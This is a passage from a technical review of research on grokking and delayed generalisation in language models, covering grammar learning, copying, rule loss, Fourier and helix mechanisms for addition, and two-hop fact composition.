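Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that Li's team defined grokking from training loss alone, without a validation set, and that it tuned the model before each test, which makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining. Tuning can have a large effect; when Muennighoff and colleagues tuned the finished OLMoE, its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 3% to 40.5%. Li's tuning was much lighter and was the same for every checkpoint within a subject, so differences between checkpoints must still start in pretraining. But the later checkpoints may just have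 learned faster from the tuning examples.

To show grokking in the original sense, Li's team would need to find that the model did much better on some training passages than on similar text kept out of training, and only later improved on the held-out text. They could start by measuring when held-out passages from the same sources reach the same loss as the training passages. If the loss settles at the same steps for both, the first event is not memorisation.

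Li's team also proposed a progress measure. For each passage, they listed the experts that contributed most in each layer, then counted how many changes would turn one passage's list into another's. Between related passages, this distance kept falling after the loss had settled, so the model was handling them in increasingly similar ways. The distance between mathematics and code passages did not fall steadily, which suggests the change was specific to related material.

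Across checkpoints, the distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, depending on the subject. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because there were at most ten checkpoints and the team used only those from after accuracy had begun to rise. Over that period, almost anything that changes steadily, including the step number, will correlate strongly with accuracy. The measure would be more convincing if it predicted whether and when another model would improve.

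### Grammar with and without the key phrase

Muckatira and colleagues tried to restore the split between training and validation examples. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a slightly wrong one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so the test needs no tuning and guessing scores 50%.

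For each pair, the team found the shortest phrase that contained the difference and the context needed to judge it, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The lag was the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed ones.

Only six of the 67 sets were suitable. The researchers dropped sets that the model learned almost at once and sets on which it never reached 80%, which left 21. They excluded six of those because the grammatical point depended on the whole sentence, so there was no shorter phrase to search for. They also required at least 100 exposed pairs and at least 80% on the unexposed pairs by the end. These steps removed sets where generalisation came immediately or not at all, although they did not select sets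 for having a lag, so the result doesn't show how common lags are across grammar.

To check that a lag was not just an effect of group size, the team split each set at random 1,000 times into two groups of the same sizes as the exposed and unexposed ones. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds for the 60-million-parameter model:

| Type of grammar | Lag in each run (steps) | Runs with a significant lag |
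|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 300, 900, not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences with "there is" | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

Five of the six sets had a significant lag in at least two runs. The exposed pairs were generally ahead in the smaller and larger models too. The 35-million-parameter model usually reached 80% on unexposed pairs sooner than the 130-million one. The researchers suggest that limited capacity forces a small model to find general patterns earlier, but the largest model also trained at half the learning rate.

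The lag is far smaller than the thousandfold one in the division run. The unexposed pairs typically took between 600 and 1,100 steps to reach 80%, roughly one and a half to three times as long as the exposed pairs. The shortest lags are imprecise because the checkpoints were 100 steps apart.

A more basic problem is that exposure was not random. Phrases made of common words are more likely to appear in web text, and the model will have seen those words in many other sentences. It may therefore have learned that "sketch" is singular sooner than it learned the same about a rare noun, whether or not it ever saw "this sketch". The random splits cannot rule this out because they spread common and rare words evenly over both groups, so the lag should disappear whether exact phrases or common words caused it.

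The team also counted exposure over the whole 2,000 steps, so a pair whose phrase first appeared at step 1,900, long after the model had passed 80%, was in the exposed group from the start. The models had not fitted their training text in any ordinary sense either, because the training loss was still falling quickly, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000.

The study would have met the original definition if the researchers had removed a random half of the phrases from the training text, counted exposure only up to each checkpoint, and found a long period with near-perfect accuracy on the phrases they kept and near-chance accuracy on those they removed. They did find that the underlying change was gradual. For the first determiner set, the correct sentence's average advantage in log-probability rose from −1.87 at step 100 to 0.23 at step 500 and 3.12 at step 2,000. The differences between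 the model's internal responses to right and wrong sentences also spread over more independent directions after the lag. In the algebra networks, the weights came to use fewer directions, but this is a measurement of weights rather than of internal responses.

### Learning to copy

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studied copying in a model with 162 million parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens. Each test contained 50 strings of random tokens, followed by a repeat of the first 12 tokens of one string. The model had to continue with the tokens that had followed them earlier. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion.

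A flat average loss does not show that the model had finished learning to copy ordinary text, as the paper's reviewers seem to have pointed out. Lv's team replied with a score for how well the model uses earlier text to predict later text, which stopped improving after about 1.85 billion tokens, long before copying accuracy rose. But this score covers every way of using context, and the random strings in the copying test are unlike normal prose. The most natural reading is that the model learned to use context in ordinary text early and extended this to random strings later, which is delayed out-of-distribution generalisation. Grokking in the original sense would require the model to copy well on training passages while still copying poorly on held-out passages of the same sort.

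The team's other arguments for the comparison are weak. Models trained with three different batch sizes learned to copy after about the same number of updates, around 38,000, even though they had seen very different amounts of text. Lv and colleagues treat this independence from the amount of data as a sign of grokking. In modular arithmetic, however, generalisation depends strongly on the amount of data. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) compared 384 configurations of small networks and found that doubling the data made generalisation about four times faster. Changing the batch size is also different from changing how many distinct examples the model can learn from.

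With dropout, the rise in copying came at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, and weight decay improved the final accuracy. Both also help networks to grok, but they help with so much else that this is weak evidence about the cause. The result is still useful in practice because it shows that a skill can improve a great deal while the training loss barely changes. Induction heads, the parts of the network responsible for copying, are better evidence about sudden changes in large models than about grokking.

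### Rules that a model learns and then loses

A model can also generalise early and then lose the ability. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it used the right pronoun after a name. Given "Sue cried because", it should prefer "she" to "he". By step 925 it was right on 94% of the test sentences, all kept out of training. By step 3,500 it was right on almost none, although the training text had not changed. It still chose "he" after "Tom cried because".

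The model retained what it had learned about such sentences, but a simpler tendency to predict "he" had taken over, because "he" is more common than "she" in the web text overall. The researchers tracked the difference between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" after girls' names. In the two runs where this measurement was reliable, the difference changed sign within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy.

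Varma's team made toy models ungrok by reducing their training data, which led the models to memorise examples instead of using the rule. Here the data stayed the same and another general pattern replaced the rule, so this was not ungrokking in the original sense, which requires a return to memorised examples.

Li and Sreedhar argue that a rule's survival depends on how often the training text supports it. The rule survived in none of the runs on web text, but it survived in all nine runs when they trained the same design on simple children's stories, in which "she" follows girls' names much more often. However, stories and web pages differ in many other ways, and the method for counting support missed many cases in the web text.

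Their edits to the training text are better evidence. In the stories, they replaced "she" with "he" after girls' names. Changing about 44% of the cases did not destroy the rule, but changing all of them destroyed it in every run. They did the same with the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound:

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 67% | 49% |
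| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% |

Scores on several other kinds of grammar stayed within five percentage points of their usual values. These edits both remove evidence for the rule and add evidence against it, so they do not show what would happen if the supporting sentences were only removed.

The researchers tried to restore the rule by adding sentences with girls' names and "she" to the web text, at up to three times their density in the stories, but the rule did not recover in any valid run. Adding the sentences before the usual time of collapse failed too. In one of those runs, the rule held while the sentences were being added, then disappeared when they stopped. The added names were different from those in the test, so the model would have had to learn a general rule about girls' names.

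The pronoun rule appeared early in all the larger public models tested, which had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. It then collapsed in the smaller of these, but in the Pythia family, a set of models released for research, the collapse no longer occurred once models reached 410 million parameters. This suggests that larger models can keep rules that small ones lose, though nobody has repeated the editing experiments at that size. Of the 42 predictions the researchers wrote down in advance, 22 came true, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They could often predict whether a rule would survive, but not how much support it needed.

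This reversal also matters for the OLMoE study, because Li, Fan and Zhou's groups contain only questions that the model went on answering correctly. Their curves therefore leave out anything the model learned and then lost.

### Delayed generalisation on film reviews

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the original pattern, but its models did not learn to predict text. Most were one-layer transformers that sorted reviews into positive and negative. The researchers trained them from scratch, with many passes over the same labelled reviews. They started from weights ten times the standard size and used weak weight decay, an approach Liu's team had used in *Omnigrok*.

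On film reviews, the network fitted its training data by about step 20,000, while test accuracy stayed near 50% until it jumped to about 87% at around step 350,000. On reviews of businesses, the delay was clear only when the network trained on 10% of the data. With more data, it fitted the training reviews and generalised at the same time. Using the smaller set lowered its accuracy by only about five percentage points.

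As on algebra tables, the delay appeared only at intermediate amounts of data. Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the fewest examples that give the best test accuracy the network can reach. Varma's team used a similar name for a different quantity, an efficiency threshold. In Zhu's runs on modular addition, the time to generalise fell from about 3,500 steps near the critical size to about 500 with more data. The change was much more gradual on reviews, perhaps because no single rule determines whether a review is positive.

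Wider networks needed more film reviews to reach the same accuracy, and average accuracy fell as width increased. Larger language models usually do better on the same data, so the researchers suspect that the unusual settings they used caused the opposite result. The finding is a poor basis for predicting how much data a large language model needs.

These networks show the original delay on real language, but only after the researchers made the training conditions worse. Showing it in pretraining would require a next-token model with ordinary starting weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest that large models may grok too quickly for us to see, because large datasets and better regularisation speed up generalisation. If the delay is too short to measure, though, this idea is hard to distinguish from the view that there is no delay.

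### When the text comes round again

Single-pass pretraining is becoming less common as good text runs short. Zuo and colleagues cite recent models trained with some sources repeated four to seven times, and one trained on synthetic text for up to 12 passes. Earlier work had found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as training on fresh text, but that further passes helped less and less.

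*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents grokking as a possible way past this shortage. A model that has run out of new text might keep training on the text it has and eventually find a general solution. The paper cites the original algebra experiments as evidence. Those experiments showed that extra training can make up for missing examples, but only above a minimum amount of data and on tasks with one exact rule.

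Zuo's team found a little direct evidence. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics exercises, repeated many times and mixed with different amounts of web text. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose and then fell as the model began to overfit. The peak came after about 30 passes through the exercises when there was very little web text, and after about 175 when there was as much web text as mathematics. In some runs, accuracy later rose again, which the researchers compare to grokking.

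A rise, a fall and a second rise look more like double descent than like the algebra runs, which had no early peak in test accuracy. Zuo and colleagues leave the second rise to future work. To call it grokking, they would have to show that the model had fitted the exercises before the second rise, and that it also improved late on similar held-out exercises. This is much easier to check with a small repeated dataset than with a trillion tokens of web text.

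## Do large models add numbers the way small ones do?

A language model could learn without the long delay and still add numbers by the method that the small networks learned. Those networks place numbers on several circles and combine the angles. To find out whether language models do the same, researchers have looked for circles inside them and then altered the circles to see whether the answers change.

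Modular addition wraps around, so a circle suits it. In ordinary addition, the last digit of the sum wraps around, but the sum itself does not. For example, 6 + 9 and 36 + 59 both end in 5. A language model could therefore use circles for part of a sum, but it also needs a way to track the size of the answer.

### Fast and slow waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on adding numbers up to 260. The questions used ordinary wording, such as "Put together 15 and 93", and the model got 99.7% of the held-out ones right. The researchers also read off a provisional answer after each of the model's 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct one, and later layers corrected it.

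Fourier analysis showed two kinds of wave in the support that each layer gave to the possible answers. Slow waves favoured all the numbers near the correct one. Fast waves, mostly with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favoured numbers with the right remainder, such as all the even ones. The team then filtered out one kind of wave at a time:

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
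|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward (the simple units after attention) | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The estimate of the sum's size comes mostly from the feed-forward layers, while the remainders depend more on attention. The errors also fit this division. Without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100, so it still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it was wrong by less than 6.

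Pretraining mattered a great deal. The same network trained on addition from random weights reached only 94.4%. It showed no sign of the fast waves, and many of its answers were off by one. A smaller version, with 124 million parameters, reached 54% from random weights, but 100% with all five random seeds when it was given a pretrained model's number embeddings, which were kept fixed during training. Those embeddings already contained waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so the network only had to learn how to use them.

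Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in two other open models that they had not trained on addition. For closed models, they could only look at the mistakes. Every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10, which they took as a hint of the same mechanism. This is weak evidence, because a person who forgets to carry the one in 36 + 59 gets 85, which is also off by 10.

Waves in the embeddings are also weak evidence unless somebody shows the model uses them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods in every pretrained model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number appears in text. They trained several kinds of network with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100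 (perfect), a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0, although the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger. Its embeddings had the right average for each last digit, but individual numbers were so scattered around those averages that the groups overlapped.

Most modern designs passed this stricter test. Fu and colleagues found that classifiers could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This is the best evidence that the number representations persist at large scale, but it doesn't show how those models use them.

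### From circles to a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with the toy networks. It studies three models with six to eight billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Without any extra training on addition, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Their description of a number a uses nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are

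cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The eight wave quantities give a position on each of four circles, and *a* gives a position along a line. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so the researchers call the combined shape a generalised helix.

A made-up score shows how the circles combine. Suppose four waves with these periods all peak at the correct answer, 95, and count equally. Then 95 scores 4, its neighbours 94 and 96 score about 1.1, and 85 and 105 score about 3.8. The highest-scoring wrong answers nearby are ten away, which would explain why so many errors are multiples of ten. The number 195 also scores 4, so the model needs something besides these circles to rule it out.

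Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, inserted the activity for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. Inserting all the activity raised it by 8.34, inserting only the nine-quantity helix raised it by 7.21, and inserting a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. So the helix captures most of what GPT-J uses to add. It did less well on some other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, where a general-purpose summary of the activity worked better.

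Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the computation through GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the two helices to the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They conclude that all three models use the clock method.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. It is fair to call the method "clock-like", but nobody has shown that it is the clock, which is a particular way of getting from two points to their sum. They could not isolate that step. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but finding a helix for the sum doesn't show how the model built it. The toy networks give reason for caution, since researchers disagreed about this same step even in networks with one layer. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answers in Llama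 than in the other two models.

### What month is six months after August?

Arithmetic with months and weekdays is closer to the toy task because both wrap around. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange both in circles, in calendar order. When asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125.

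The researchers changed the named day by moving the model's activity to another point on the circle and replacing everything else at that position with an average. In the early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as copying in all the activity for the new day, so the model uses the circle to identify the day in the question. But this doesn't show that the model adds by moving around the circle. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as by guessing. Mistral and Llama did hardly any better than chance when the same problems were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

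In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested directly how Llama-3.1-8B does the addition. They found that the model combines the month and the number of months to add at the last position in the prompt, in layer 18. No circle of months appeared at that position until layers 22 to 25. The model seemed to add in some other form and convert the result to a month afterwards.

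The researchers confirmed this by patching activity between different kinds of question. August is month 8, so six months later is month 14, or February. When they moved the activity from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. If it added on a circle of twelve, it would hold a 2 at this point, or a position equivalent to 2. Across all the month questions, such transfers produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently, although both mean March. In the other direction, activity from 6 + 8 made the model answer a month question with "February".

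The extra 100 makes sense if the model represents the sum mainly with waves whose periods divide 100, since these take the same values at 14 and 114. The team found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Some wrong answers arose only in the final conversion. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, transfers still showed the correct sum 63% of the time.

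Most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from 28 units, about 0.2% of those in its feed-forward part. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in that part left it at 86%. The 28 units fall into groups by period, and each group's outputs add up to a point on a circle that represents the remainder when the sum is divided by that period.

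This comes close to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each of Llama's feed-forward units multiplies two quantities, as the trigonometric identities require. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 units received a different addend through each input. On plain sums, however, every unit had both numbers mixed into both inputs, so the match with the identities is incomplete. Feucht and colleagues don't claim that other models work the same way, and they did not study how Llama turns 14 into February.

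The calendar result counts against the idea that findings about the toy networks carry over simply to large models. The toy networks' solution would have been ideal for this task, and the model already represented the months in circles, but it used its general method for adding ordinary numbers. Someone who had found only the circles would probably have guessed the wrong method.

### A bag of heuristics

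Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because Kantamneni and Tegmark also used two of the four models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The other two were Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

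In the smaller Llama, about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later feed-forward layers were enough for most of its arithmetic. Nikankin's team plotted when each unit was active across many arithmetic problems. One unit responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder when divided by some number. The team sorted 91% of the important units into such types, counting a unit as a match if its activity overlapped enough with that type's rule.

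They tested the account by switching units off. When they removed all the units for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Removing units for several rules that applied to the same sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number for rules that didn't apply. Each rule adds a little support for the answer, and no single rule gives it alone.

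The model's errors also fit this explanation. The sums it got wrong had slightly more matching units than those it got right, but the units gave the correct answer less total support.

Anthropic's 2025 study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 offers some support to both sides. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using parts called features, which are easier to interpret. They then traced which features influenced which others on this one prompt, and found several paths running in parallel. One combined the rough sizes "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

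The last-digit path relied on features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This intermediate step is needed because a feature that adds up its inputs and cuts off negative totals can't respond to all pairs that sum to 5 and to no others. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it is active for both correct pairs, it must be active for at least one of the wrong ones.

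The team checked the paths by suppressing features in the original model. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. But suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, when adding the remaining 6 to itself would give 92, so the match in the first case may be partly luck.

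The same table entry was also active in very different text. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995. Replacing it with the entry for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This mechanism is more general than a memorised list of sums, although it doesn't resemble the method taught in school. When asked how it had found 95, Claude described the school method, carrying the one.

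### Do the two accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same units. A unit that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule about last digits, and it is also part of a wave of period 10. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 may be the crest of a much slower wave. Switching off either unit should make the model worse at the sums where that unit is active, whichever description is right. The knock-out experiments show that these units matter, but not which description is correct. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) gives a similar account of how models compare measurements, and acknowledges that the account does not uniquely identify the mechanism.

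The accounts do differ on how the units relate. Nikankin's team call the heuristics unrelated, whereas a circular method needs the units to be coordinated. Feucht's experiments favour coordination, at least in one layer of one model. Units with the same period together produce the right point on a circle, and the model uses the same units for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Unrelated rules could behave this way, but there would be no reason to expect it.

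The studies also focus on different stages. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin's important units are spread over layers 16 to 32, and a simple classifier can already read the answer from about layer 16. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the two inputs combine in layer 18. Many of the heuristic units probably help convert an already computed sum into a particular answer token. This would also fit GPT-J, whose later layers mainly read out the result.

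Some of the computation doesn't fit the wave description. Claude had features for answers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, which are hard to express as waves. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important units with values from their formula, the model kept only about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. So the main method is organised, but less regular parts of the computation also affect the answer.

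Language models, like the toy networks, use several circles that each narrow down the answer, but they choose the circles differently. A network trained on addition modulo 113 can use almost any frequencies, and its choice varies with the random seed. Language models settle on periods of 2, 5 and 10, and Fu's classifiers could hardly recover remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. When Fu's team trained networks on addition written in base 15, the periods became 3, 5 and 15, so the way people write numbers seems to determine the periods. A language model also has to estimate size, which has no meaning in modular arithmetic.

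These circuit studies mostly cover short sums whose answer is a single token. Longer numbers need extra mechanisms to pass carries between groups of digits. *Close enough?* (2026) describes later work in which models used separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number was one token. It also describes a model of ten-digit addition in which noise pushes a carry signal over a boundary and makes a digit wrong by one. The toy networks have no equivalent because they produce each answer in one step.

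### The same circles, a different history

In the toy networks, the circles formed after the network had memorised its training examples. A language model with similar circles need not have gone through the same stages, because circles can form without any sums to memorise. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer on web text arranged so that two numbers never appeared together in its input. Its embeddings still scored 45 out of 100 for the last digit and 86 for odd and even. The words around a number, in dates or prices for instance, were enough to produce some of the structure. Zhou's experiment with fixed embeddings also shows that a network can use such circles for addition without having formed them itself.

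Conversely, a network can grok with almost no sign of the decimal circles. Fu's team trained transformers from random weights on sums up to 999, with each number as a single token. The networks went through only about 500,000 different sums, roughly 1,000 times each. With one common optimiser, one run grokked and another never generalised. Their embeddings showed almost none of the usual structure for remainders, though they may have contained circles with other periods.

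There is little direct evidence about how language models learn addition over the course of training. Nikankin's team examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristic units of the finished model appeared gradually, and switching off 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The heuristics did not replace an earlier method during this period. But the copy from step 23,000 was the first they found with good arithmetic, so any period of memorising would probably have come before it.

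Fu and colleagues also tracked a transformer's number embeddings during pretraining. Both the waves and the classifier's scores rose smoothly, which they contrast with grokking. But smooth growth inside a network doesn't rule grokking out, because the circles in Nanda's toy network also formed gradually while test accuracy stayed flat. Grokking would mean that the model could answer sums from its training text long before it could answer new ones, and neither study separated the two. Researchers could test this by comparing how early copies of an open model answer sums that had appeared in their training text and equally difficult ones that had not.

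## Do failures on new combinations persist in large models?

Longer training may not fix a network's failures on new kinds of input, because the network already has a solution that fits all its training data. Researchers commonly test whether a network can combine facts it has learned separately. If it has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to answer "In what year was Barack's wife born?" Researchers call this a two-hop question. The first hop leads to Michelle, known as the bridge, and the second leads to 1964.

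### Combining facts and comparing them

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about an invented world. Each of the world's 2,000 entities had 20 relations to other, randomly chosen entities, which gave 40,000 single facts. The training data contained all of these, plus about 274,000 two-hop facts made by chaining pairs of them. The researchers kept 5% of the single facts (2,000) out of the chains, so the network saw them only as single facts.

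The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it got at most 9.2% of new chains right, even when they were made from facts it had already used in other chains. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these was almost perfect, a clear case of grokking. But its accuracy on chains of the 2,000 set-aside facts was still zero after two million steps, more than 3,000 passes through the data, even though it could recall both facts in each chain.

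In a second task, the network learned the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities, and had to judge which of two entities had the higher value. Wang's team again kept some of the single facts, here 10%, out of the training comparisons. The network grokked this task too, and this time it also succeeded on comparisons that used the set-aside facts.

The researchers used activation patching to explain the difference. In the two-hop task, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. A transformer's layers have separate weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up. Training pushes the network to store that copy only if the fact appears as the second hop of some training example. The set-aside facts never did, so the upper layers had no copy of them.

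Comparing two ages doesn't require this second copy, because the lower layers look up both ages at the same time and the upper layers only compare them. A fact learned in isolation is therefore already stored in the layers that look it up.

The same picture explains the delay. A network that memorises everything has to store about 314,000 training facts. One that chains facts stores at most 80,000, two copies of each of the 40,000 single facts, so weight decay favours it in the long run. Varma's team made the same efficiency argument, but here every new entity brings new facts that both kinds of network must store. Wang and colleagues accordingly found that the relative delay depended on the number of chains per single fact and did not change when they enlarged the whole world. With 18 chains per fact instead of 7.2, the network reached 96.7% on new chains of familiar facts before it had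 finished fitting its training data, though it still failed on the set-aside facts.

### The second fact is the problem

In the original experiment, neither fact in a test chain had appeared in a chain during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated it with chains in which only one of the facts was new to chaining. They also trained a looped transformer, whose upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. It in effect runs the same four layers twice, with the output of the first run as the input to the second.

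| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training chains | Used in training chains | Perfect, after a delay | 100% |
| Learned only on its own | Used in training chains | Partial success, later still | 97% |
| Used in training chains | Learned only on its own | Near chance | 97% |
| Learned only on its own | Learned only on its own | Near chance | 84% |

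The ordinary network fails whenever the second fact has not appeared in a chain during training, as the two-copies account predicts. A new first fact causes fewer failures because the lower layers learn to represent the bridge in much the same way whichever fact leads to it. Zhang's team tested this by taking the network's representation of a bridge reached from one fact and inserting it into a chain that reached the same bridge from a different fact. At first the network usually answered incorrectly after the swap, but it began to answer correctly at about the time that its accuracy on new chains rose.

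Their measurements also show that, when the network recalls a single fact, it has already found the answer by layer 5, and a simple linear formula predicts almost exactly what the upper layers then do to it. Those layers convert the answer into an output, which is all that training on single facts requires of them. When the researchers trained just the upper layers on the set-aside facts, presented in the network's internal form instead of as words, chaining improved substantially without any new two-hop examples.

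A loop is a simpler but incomplete fix, which works because both hops use the same copy of each fact. Wang's team had already found that sharing weights between layers helped. With a design modelled on Llama, accuracy was 54% when neither fact had appeared in a chain during training. On sentences built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the two designs got 66% and 62% of such chains right.

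*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* reports a similar dependence on the training data. Its networks also generalised first to familiar facts and then to less familiar ones, but they had to be trained on particular combinations to succeed on the second hop.

### A grammar rule that arrives late

In other cases, longer training does produce success on a new kind of input. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, such as "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?" A network could learn to do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by using sentence structure to find the main clause's auxiliary and moving that. Only the second rule works on "The dog that can bark will sleep", where the first auxiliary is "can" but the right one to move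 is "will". The training sentences fitted both rules, but the test sentences fitted only the second.

Accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences levelled off early. The average score on the structural test was still below 40% at that point, which is when earlier studies had stopped training. After 300,000 steps, the score was a little below 90%. On a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, the average score rose from below 50% to a little below 80%. These averages are over ten random seeds, and some runs scored close to 100%.

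Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking and describe it as a shift from memorisation to generalisation. "Memorisation" seems the wrong word, because the networks were already getting new sentences of the familiar kind right. They had learned one general rule, which was later replaced by another. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds of change for this reason, and argues that the training data strongly influences which rule a network learns.

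One likely reason that longer training helped here, but not with the two-hop chains, is that the training data contained everything needed to learn the better grammar rule. Every training sentence was evidence about sentence structure, and a network that used the structure could fit all of them. With the two-hop chains, an extra copy of the set-aside facts in the upper layers would not have improved the network's performance on any training example, and weight decay would, if anything, have removed it.

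Greater depth did not reliably help either. The team tried two to ten layers, and networks of intermediate depth were the most likely to learn the structural rule and came closest to following the branching structure of the sentence in their computations. This is evidence against relying on depth alone to improve a small model, but it reveals little about large language models, which train on far more varied text. Murty's team cite 2022 work by Aaron Mueller and others, which found that pretraining makes language models tend towards rules based on structure.

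### Two-hop questions in language models

Language models had trouble with two-hop questions before anyone trained a toy model to grok them. Wang and colleagues, summarising work up to 2024, wrote that models can often recall both facts but fail to combine them, and that larger models were no better at combining them. The difficulty arises when a model answers immediately. If it first writes "Barack's wife is Michelle", it has only one fact left to look up.

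*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the combined answers could not already have been in their training data. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one of the facts came from pretraining. This roughly fits the toy experiments. Ordinary text mentions a well-known fact in many connections, so a large model has already been trained to use it in a chain.

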